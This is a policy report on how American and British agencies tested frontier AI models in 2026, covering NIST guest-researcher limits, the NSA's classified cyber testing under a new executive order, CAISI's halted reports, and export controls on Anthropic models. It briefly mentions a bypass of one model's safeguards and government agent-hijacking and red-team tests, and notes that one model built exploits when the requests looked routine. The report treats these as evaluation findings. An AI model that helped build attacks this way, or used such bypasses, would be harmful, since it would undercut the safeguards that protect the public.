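On 12 February the Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news site in Colorado, reported that NIST was limiting foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years. They would get two-year agreements and could apply for a third year. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally, and laboratory leaders would have to show that they could not find a qualified American before bringing in a foreigner.

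The order of the reviews depended on a researcher's country. NIST planned to review people from "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, by 31 March. People from "medium-risk" countries would follow by 30 September, and those from "low-risk" countries, including the Five Eyes and the G7, by the end of the year.

The three-year limit would have affected doctoral students most, since a science doctorate often takes five to seven years. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), researchers understood that NIST would count time they had already spent there toward the limit. A fourth-year student could therefore have been over the limit on the day it took effect. NIST scientists also understood that the rule covered permanent residents. Supervisors told some foreign researchers that their access would end on 31 March.

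Nobody outside NIST knows exactly how many people were at risk. A government official told the Boulder Reporting Lab that NIST had about 500 foreign guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. Senator John Hickenlooper later referred to reports that NIST had tried to expel more than 500, which is roughly the whole group. A cap on students and postdocs alone would have affected fewer people, though the country reviews could have affected the rest.

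Before the story broke, Democratic staff on the House science committee wrote to NIST on 28 January and asked for answers by 13 February. When NIST did not reply, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February. They asked to see the policy in writing, and asked whether NIST had changed any contracts and whether a laboratory could appeal on behalf of a researcher. They told him to stop until Congress had considered the matter, and gave him until 25 February to reply and brief their staff.

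Lofgren and McClain Delaney accepted that NIST had to protect sensitive research. They objected that the reported changes went far beyond what congressional auditors had recommended in 2023, and that secrecy alone could drive people away. Stephenson (2026) reported in *NIST misses second U.S. House members' deadline to explain limits* that NIST missed the second deadline too. Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not compel an answer.

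Burkhardt told NIST's researchers in a 6 March email that there was "no explicit ban" on foreign associates from any country and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay, according to the Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). Group leaders told foreign researchers that the March deadline no longer applied. NIST stopped shortening contracts, but it did not restore the original end dates of those it had already shortened, and managers still seemed to be reviewing them.

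The cap was probably real, at least as a spoken instruction. Several people at NIST independently described it to two publications, and researchers saw changed end dates in their agreements. On 17 February, a NIST spokesperson had defended "the policy changes" as a way to reduce risk to the country. By early March, NIST was calling the policy "under development", according to *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* (Zhang, 2026). Burkhardt's email could reflect either a retreat under pressure or a plan he had never formally adopted.

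Burkhardt's email is the latest known statement of the rules. On that basis, NIST now has no general cap or ban by country, but it can still refuse or shorten individual agreements. Burkhardt also wrote that NIST was reviewing its research security procedures, so the terms could tighten again. The decision has since passed to Arvind Raman, who became NIST's director on 30 June, according to NIST (2026). At his confirmation hearing in March, Raman promised access to "the best talent" with suitable safeguards, but he would not commit to letting current doctoral students finish their work at NIST.

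No source shows that the dispute affected CAISI's guest researchers. The news reports focus on physics and quantum laboratories, and neither they nor the congressional letter mentions CAISI. Because CAISI is part of NIST, it would presumably have had to follow any agency-wide rule. A three-year limit might have mattered less there, since AI testing projects are usually much shorter than a doctorate. The country reviews and the need for the director's personal approval could have been more serious obstacles, especially for a Chinese or Iranian specialist.

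Some harm occurred regardless of the final rule. People at NIST told the Boulder Reporting Lab in March that foreign colleagues were leaving as soon as they could, despite the email. The head of Icarus Quantum, a quantum computing company, announced that the company would leave Colorado because it needed to find other fabrication facilities. A foreign AI researcher with a choice of employers had good reason to be wary of an agency that could change its terms without written notice.

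### Three applicants

To compare the rules, suppose that the posts in the table are open again in late 2026 on their most recent terms, and that three researchers apply to both institutes. All three have the right skills, and none is an American citizen.

AISI could hire a Canadian who has lived in London for three years to work on model transparency or the misuse red team. She has lived in the UK long enough for a CTC, so she also meets the institute's preference. She could also apply for a policy post, because she is a Commonwealth citizen with the right to work.

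The chemical and biological team is harder to join. She would have been ineligible for the reserved January 2025 post however long she had lived in the UK. Under the September 2026 terms, she is two years short of the five years' residence that AISI normally expects for SC, and about seven years short for DV. If the five-year minimum in the open invitation applies, she could seek DV in two years. Her Canadian citizenship might then help, given the question on the form, but AISI has not promised it would.

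CAISI could not employ her. She might become a guest researcher if a university paid her, and the reported NIST plan put Canada in the low-risk group. An American agency can give a foreigner limited access to classified information for a specific project, but she would still be ineligible for the cyber offence post, which requires both citizenship and a full TS/SCI clearance.

**A Briton who has just returned from eight years in California** meets the nationality rules for any British post, including a reserved one. AISI could hire him for model transparency after BPSS checks, though he would have to account for his years abroad. He does not yet have the two years of recent residence that a CTC usually requires, so he is a weaker candidate than the Canadian under AISI's stated preference.

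His absence matters most for DV. He lived in Britain for only the first two of the past ten years. For two years after his return, each month in London adds a month of residence, but an earlier British month drops out of the ten-year period. His total stays at two years until the second anniversary of his return and reaches five only on the fifth. The Canadian would meet the same five-year minimum three years before he does, although she might still face a nationality restriction. Vetting staff have some discretion over residence, so a Briton with well-documented years at an American company might not have to wait so long.

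His time in California is of little use at CAISI, because even permanent residence would not meet its citizenship rule. If he had become an American citizen, he could apply for the frontier assessment post without a clearance, and dual nationality would not by itself prevent him from getting a clearance later.

**An Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States** can work for almost any American AI company, and if she is seeking citizenship, the federal pay law may allow an agency to pay her. But CAISI's rule excludes her from every job there, including those that involve no secrets. The reported NIST restrictions would have applied to her as a guest researcher despite her permanent residence. Sources did not name India as a high-risk country, and it belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the G7, so NIST would probably have reviewed her agreement with the medium-risk group in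 September.

As soon as she naturalised, she could apply for the frontier assessment and agent security posts. For the cyber offence post, she would first need another employer to sponsor her for TS/SCI clearance, and investigators would ask about her relatives in India.

AISI could hire her for model transparency now and sponsor her visa, even if she had never lived in Britain. She would not meet the CTC preference for about two years, and DV would take at least five. But she could start the unclassified research in London years before she could do similar work as a government employee in Washington. If she stayed away from the United States for long, however, she could lose the permanent residence she needs to become a citizen.

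## 2026: American model testing moves to the security agencies

In early 2026 CAISI was the federal government's main tester of new AI models. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Four weeks later, President Trump gave the leading role in testing models for hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

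The change followed Anthropic's April announcement of a model called Mythos. The company said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and at first gave it only to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Trump's order to Mythos and describes federal agencies scrambling for access to the model.

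A draft of the order would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before the White House planned to announce its signing, CyberScoop (2026) reported. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. Trump made three officials responsible for both: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the commerce secretary (acting through NIST's director), among others. The text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI.

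For a company that takes part, the process should work roughly as follows:

1. The agencies build secret tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. While a model is still in development, the company asks the government whether it reaches the threshold.
3. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
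4. The company and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The company releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or permit.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from about 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still comply with the order.

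The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, points out that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisation builds the tests. It also warns that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join, and that government systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

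Companies can refuse early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". In practice the NSA needs a company's help to test a model before release. Afterwards it can test the public version like any other customer, and the order does not require it to tell the company the result.

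Commentators disagreed about how large a change this was. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious and custodial policy, while CSIS concluded that supporters of rapid AI development still had the upper hand. The order partly supports both views, because it gives the government a new power to judge models but puts almost no duty on the companies that make them.

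### What the NSA's director decides

In one sentence, the order directs the three officials to run the classified tests, determine the threshold, and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes the sentence to mean that the director also decides whether each model crosses it. This reading is plausible because someone has to decide and the order names no one else.

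Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, went further in a letter to the White House. Budd (2026) wrote that the order had empowered the NSA director to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording offers less support for this claim, because the instruction to all three officials includes sharing. But the assessments come from a classified process in which the NSA has most of the expertise, so its director could probably block their release anyway.

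NIST has the least say in the determination itself. The agencies must consult its director while they design the tests and the framework. On the determination, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials, but is not required to consult NIST's director.

| Task | Who is responsible | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
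| Build the classified tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Its director is consulted |
| Set the threshold | NSA director | None required |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Its director is consulted |
| Choose trusted partners | Developers and the federal government | Not specified |
| Run unclassified tests under CAISI's own agreements | CAISI | Leads |

The last row comes from CAISI's existing remit, which Trump's order did not change. CAISI could therefore keep testing the same models as the NSA, but its results had no formal role in deciding which models the government would treat as dangerous.

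### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials were growing more worried at the time that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons.

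CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not explain the pause. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Nobody has published the instruction, so it is unclear when the pause was supposed to end, or whether it covered every model, only American ones, or only certain kinds of result. If the pause was meant to last only until the new system was ready, the 1 August deadline would have been an obvious time to lift it, but members of Congress were still asking that month why the reports had stopped.

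### What has appeared since June

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, more than five weeks after news of the pause. The same month, CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed the hacking skills of another Chinese model. Either the pause did not stop all public reports on models, or it had exceptions for Chinese ones.

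The GLM-5.2 assessment also contained results for American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores on two cyber tests for an early version of Mythos, the model that had led to Trump's order:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

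ExploitBench, which is public, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CTF-Archive, also public, is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

CAISI ran the American models with the companies' separate safety filters switched off, though the models could still refuse requests. An ordinary customer could not have made these measurements. Officials allowed CAISI to publish this table, which suggests they were not trying to keep every sign of American models' hacking ability secret. Both assessments were about the Chinese models, however, and CAISI does not appear to have published one devoted to a new American model since June.

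Other work continued to appear under the centre's new name, CAISSI. In October, Scale AI released DualChem to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, FedScoop reported. The centre also published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing, according to NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft the centre released on 24 November, gives guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

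CAISI still publishes on methods, and it published on Chinese models after the pause began, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in early November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The public has mainly lost reports on how dangerous new American models are, the reports that a company deciding whether to install one or a legislator deciding whether to regulate them would most want to read.

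### The NSA asks for every model

By late August the voluntary testing programme had been set up, and the NSA had a key role in it. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). According to Bennet's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the NSA was discussing tests with developers at the time.

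Kosiba's aim was broader than the order's framework, which offers early access only to models above the cyber threshold. The broader aim makes practical sense because the NSA cannot tell which models cross the threshold without testing some that don't, and a company's own estimate may be wrong. But a company with a weak model gains little from handing it over, and the order gives the NSA no power to require it.

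The NSA also wants models for its own use. In his memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also told the NSA to use its AI Security Center to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The agency that judges whether a model is dangerous may therefore also be the developer's customer and security adviser.

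This could make companies cautious about early access. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The order does allow for limits on how the government uses a model it receives for testing, and for protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Whether a company can trust those limits depends on terms the government has not made public.

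In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Testing was still exposed to disputes between the White House and a developer, even at a powerful intelligence agency.

### Leadership, a new name and the White House

Leadership turnover left CAISI in a poor position to defend its role in 2026. The administration hired a new director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as the centre's acting director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

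The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

White House officials had been involved in running the centre since the spring, according to a senior Commerce official who spoke to the news site The Information. The official said that in about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage it jointly with his department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) brought the account to a wider audience. If the account is right, Cairncross was already one of CAISI's managers when he told it to stop publishing, so the instruction was not simply interference by a rival office. Budd addressed his letter of complaint to Cairncross and Kratsios.

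By early October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean the centre now studies only systems far more capable than people. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI" but keeps the main tasks Lutnick set in 2025, such as leading unclassified tests.

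On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI. Trump had just chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government.

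In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account supports The Information's report on the direction of the change but does not confirm that three people moved. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, which officially remains part of NIST.

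Critics feared that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being close to the president might bring influence and money to the centre. No one has shown that the White House altered a finding, but an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell who approved or withheld a report.

### The arguments for secrecy and publication

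A detailed report on a model's hacking skills can help attackers choose their tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. A criminal reading this learns that the model will help if the request looks like ordinary technical work.

That warning revealed little, because anyone could download GLM-5.2 and discover the same thing. Secrecy matters more for a model that only its developer and a few partners can use. A foreign intelligence service would learn from a high score which company's model was worth stealing, and a description of the tests might reveal software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. There is also a case for leaving these tests to the NSA even if the results are public, because its staff know how skilled attackers work. Budd himself called the NSA's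 expertise and resources "critical" to understanding the risks.

Budd nevertheless asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI continuing to supply the public research.

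His example covers the kind of report that the pause did not stop. His argument about helping researchers applies equally to American models, whose flaws businesses also need to know about.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected mainly that nobody outside the NSA has a chance to catch an error, because its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

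CAISI's published scores show how easily the weight given to each test could change which models are covered. If the NSA set its threshold at 50%, only Mythos Preview would be a covered frontier model on ExploitBench, which tests browser attacks. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would be covered too, and Opus 4.8, at 48.4%, would miss by less than the margin of error. Researchers can argue about which test better predicts real attacks when the scores are public, but when they are secret, OpenAI may not even know that the NSA had a choice between tests.

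Liu proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives none.

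Her plan would add an independent check without making any test results public. The check would probably catch some technical errors, but most of the proposed centres work closely with the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Their reviewers would need clearances, and most foreign researchers would still be excluded.

The government could also publish scores while keeping the test questions secret, as CAISI already does with PortBench, a private software test. For a classified cyber test, officials could publish an overall score after a model's release and withhold the tasks, the methods and any unfixed flaws. Foreign spies would still learn something, but much less than from a full report, and customers would have the score when deciding whether to use the model. The case for secrecy is strongest before release and for the tests themselves,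 and much weaker for hiding every result once a model is on sale.

### What an uncleared CAISI researcher could still do

The July report on GLM-5.2 best shows what work remained open to CAISI's uncleared staff. CAISI does not say which of the report's authors had clearances, but none of the methods it describes obviously required one.

As with DeepSeek's models, the researchers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on CAISI's own servers. They repeated two of the developer's tests to check that they had set it up correctly, then compared it with American models, which they accessed through the companies' online services. For some tests they used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AISI that anyone can use.

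They could also study weaknesses in the models. To test for agent hijacking, they first tried 31 public attacks, none of which succeeded against GLM-5.2, and then used an automated system to search for better ones. This research takes machine learning skill and has direct security value, but it doesn't require secret intelligence.

The biology testing was more restricted. CAISI asked the models sensitive questions and measured how often they answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A long, detailed answer can still be useless to someone making a weapon. CAISI did not explain why it left out accuracy. Checking accuracy may have required information that the researchers could not use, or could not publish without confirming dangerous facts.

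An uncleared researcher could also write guidance, develop tests with outside partners such as Scale AI, and examine unreleased American models under the centre's voluntary agreements. Only cleared colleagues could join the testing done in classified settings. Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, but did not explain it.

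Uncleared researchers could not see the NSA's tests, and could learn the threshold only if officials chose to disclose it. If such a researcher found that a new model was mediocre at hacking, and the NSA then designated it as a covered frontier model, the NSA might have found an ability that the public tests missed, or its own test might be faulty. The researcher could rerun the public tests and look for mistakes, but could not compare the two sets of results to find out which was wrong.

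## 2026: foreign researchers and access to unreleased models

In 2026, foreign researchers who tested AI could lose access to the models even if their work required no secret documents. In June the American government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped that request in October.

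### The June restriction on foreign users

The two models in the June case were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying system. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block its strongest hacking abilities. It offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to far fewer customers.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable or Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't practically separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its weaker models stayed available.

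The letter came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence it would not otherwise need. Its legal basis was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). An article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier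 model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique worked in only one narrow case and could get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which foreigners could still use. Kessler said the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. It is unclear whether CAISI had tested the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

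### How showing technology to a foreigner can be an export

American law treats some disclosures inside the country as "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows a controlled blueprint to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law counts this as an export to the colleague's home country. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, uses nearly the same example to explain the Fable 5 case.

The June letter extended this idea to an online service. Fable 5 stays on a server and its users never receive a copy, but the government treated access to the model's abilities as an export. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could also give foreigners access indirectly. For example, an internal coding tool might pass a foreign employee's questions to the model without the employee knowing.

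Export regulations do not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons. But press accounts of the letter refer to "foreign nationals" and "non-citizen employees", so it is unclear whether Anthropic employees who were permanent residents were allowed to use the models. This matters because many American researchers in the field were born abroad.

The letter made no reported exception for people with security clearances. A British scientist with Developed Vetting (DV) needed a licence, as did a foreigner with no clearance.

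Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, found the government's case persuasive. If officials believe that foreigners can unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That reasoning is weaker if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, because a foreign attacker could have switched models. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that export controls need physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods, and that software has none.

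Other critics worried more about allies and immigrants. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had acted before the classified testing process in Trump's order of 2 June could have begun.

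### From export licences to approved partners

By 27 June, Lutnick had let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for any export, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so its foreign staff could use the models again. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain access on 1 July.

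By then the administration was also making informal requests. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners given access to their most restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

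Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The threat of another export order probably made later requests harder to refuse.

### The earlier report about Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to AISI to test. Jones (2026) described this in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* as the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that, earlier in the year, AISI had been the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models.

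Anthropic said that only "a set of US organisations" could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the American government to add domestic and international partners. The first reports concerned only Anthropic's decision about this restricted model, but the White House request reported two weeks later covered two companies and their new models generally.

The two events may still have had the same cause. The American official who defended the later request said the policy applied to "every new frontier model", which suggests it already covered Mythos 5.1. However, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Both facts fit a policy of American review first if American agencies had finished reviewing Astra before AISI tested it, but nobody has confirmed that they had. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать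 ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) says that Anthropic limited AISI's access after a request in late September, but that request cannot be the whole explanation because Mythos 5.1 had launched weeks earlier.

On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the missing test. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and pointed to the Astra test, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

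### The White House request and its reversal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the administration has reversed the request |
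| 12 October | The British government says that AISI is testing the latest models |

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that had helped to halt CAISI's public reports in June. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that it wanted to go first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

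Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, though the company would not discuss it with the outlet. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI gave Bloomberg no comment, and the White House press office did not reply to either outlet. According to Kommersant, Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

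In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the models launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI could presumably have used them after launch like any other customer. But it would have lost the chance to warn the companies before release, and perhaps access to special versions with weaker safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was a greater loss because it never went on public sale.

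The reversal, like the request, was informal. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits this evaluation to work with developers and the American government. It doesn't name the models, mention the hold, or state whether AISI will get future models at the same time as the Americans.

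Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that companies restored AISI's access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the hold may have lasted longer or shorter. Neither government has published the date of the White House's request. The Telegraph's story appeared 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched, and it is unclear whether AISI has tested that model since.

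### Why British vetting did not settle the matter

The official's stated reasons were the nationality of the companies and the order in which governments should see their models. Clearing every AISI researcher to DV level would not have addressed either reason, and nobody is reported to have objected to how Britain vets AISI's staff.

A clearance covers only the secrets of the government that grants it. Allies can agree to accept each other's clearances for particular exchanges, but a British clearance doesn't oblige the United States to share anything. It also doesn't oblige a company to share an unreleased model, because the model belongs to its developer.

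AISI also has no legal power to demand access to a model. It depends on voluntary arrangements, and the agreement the two institutes signed in 2024 gave it no right to American companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would require legislation. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the United States then imposed another export order, the company would have to choose between the two laws, and might keep the model out of Britain.

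The June order applied to people mainly based on their nationality, and the September request based on the institution they worked for. The table shows who each would have affected, according to press accounts of the terms.

| Person | June export order | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Briton at AISI with DV | Needs a licence | Waits for American review |
| American at AISI | Unclear, as a citizen working for a foreign government | Waits for American review |
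| Briton on a work visa at Anthropic in California | Needs a licence | Not affected |
| American at CAISI | No licence needed | Not affected |

### American review first, or testing in parallel

The American case for getting access first is strongest for models that are very good at hacking. If such a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power stations, each additional organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. A short delay gives American agencies time to repair their systems before the model spreads. Trump's order of 2 June likewise puts the government ahead of other trusted partners.

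This argument applies less well to a close ally. Hospitals and banks in Britain and the United States use much of the same software, so American agencies may also need to fix a flaw that AISI finds in London. The argument is also weak once a model is on sale to the public, because attackers can then use it too.

The British government has not published a detailed case for parallel testing. Its spokesperson came closest on 9 September, saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

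The practical reason for parallel testing is mostly time. Suppose a company gives governments a model 30 days before release. If AISI must wait for American agencies to finish and they take 20 days, AISI has 10 days left. If they take all 30, the company releases the model without a British result. If both test in parallel, each has the full 30 days and can check a surprising finding with the other while the company still has time to fix the problem.

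With parallel testing, more people would hold the model during its most sensitive month, so the United States could reasonably ask AISI to meet strict security conditions. Vetting would be useful as part of an agreement on how AISI stores a model and who may use it. Another compromise would be to set a fixed limit on the American head start, perhaps a week. Neither government has announced terms of either kind, so AISI's access still depends on the companies' willingness to share and on the White House not objecting again.

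## What happened to mixed research teams

AISI more than tripled its research staff while its name, remit and leadership changed. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and over 100 by March 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department at the time, DSIT (2026). It employed about 200 people in June 2026, including policy, operations and national security staff, according to its advertisement for a new head (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*).

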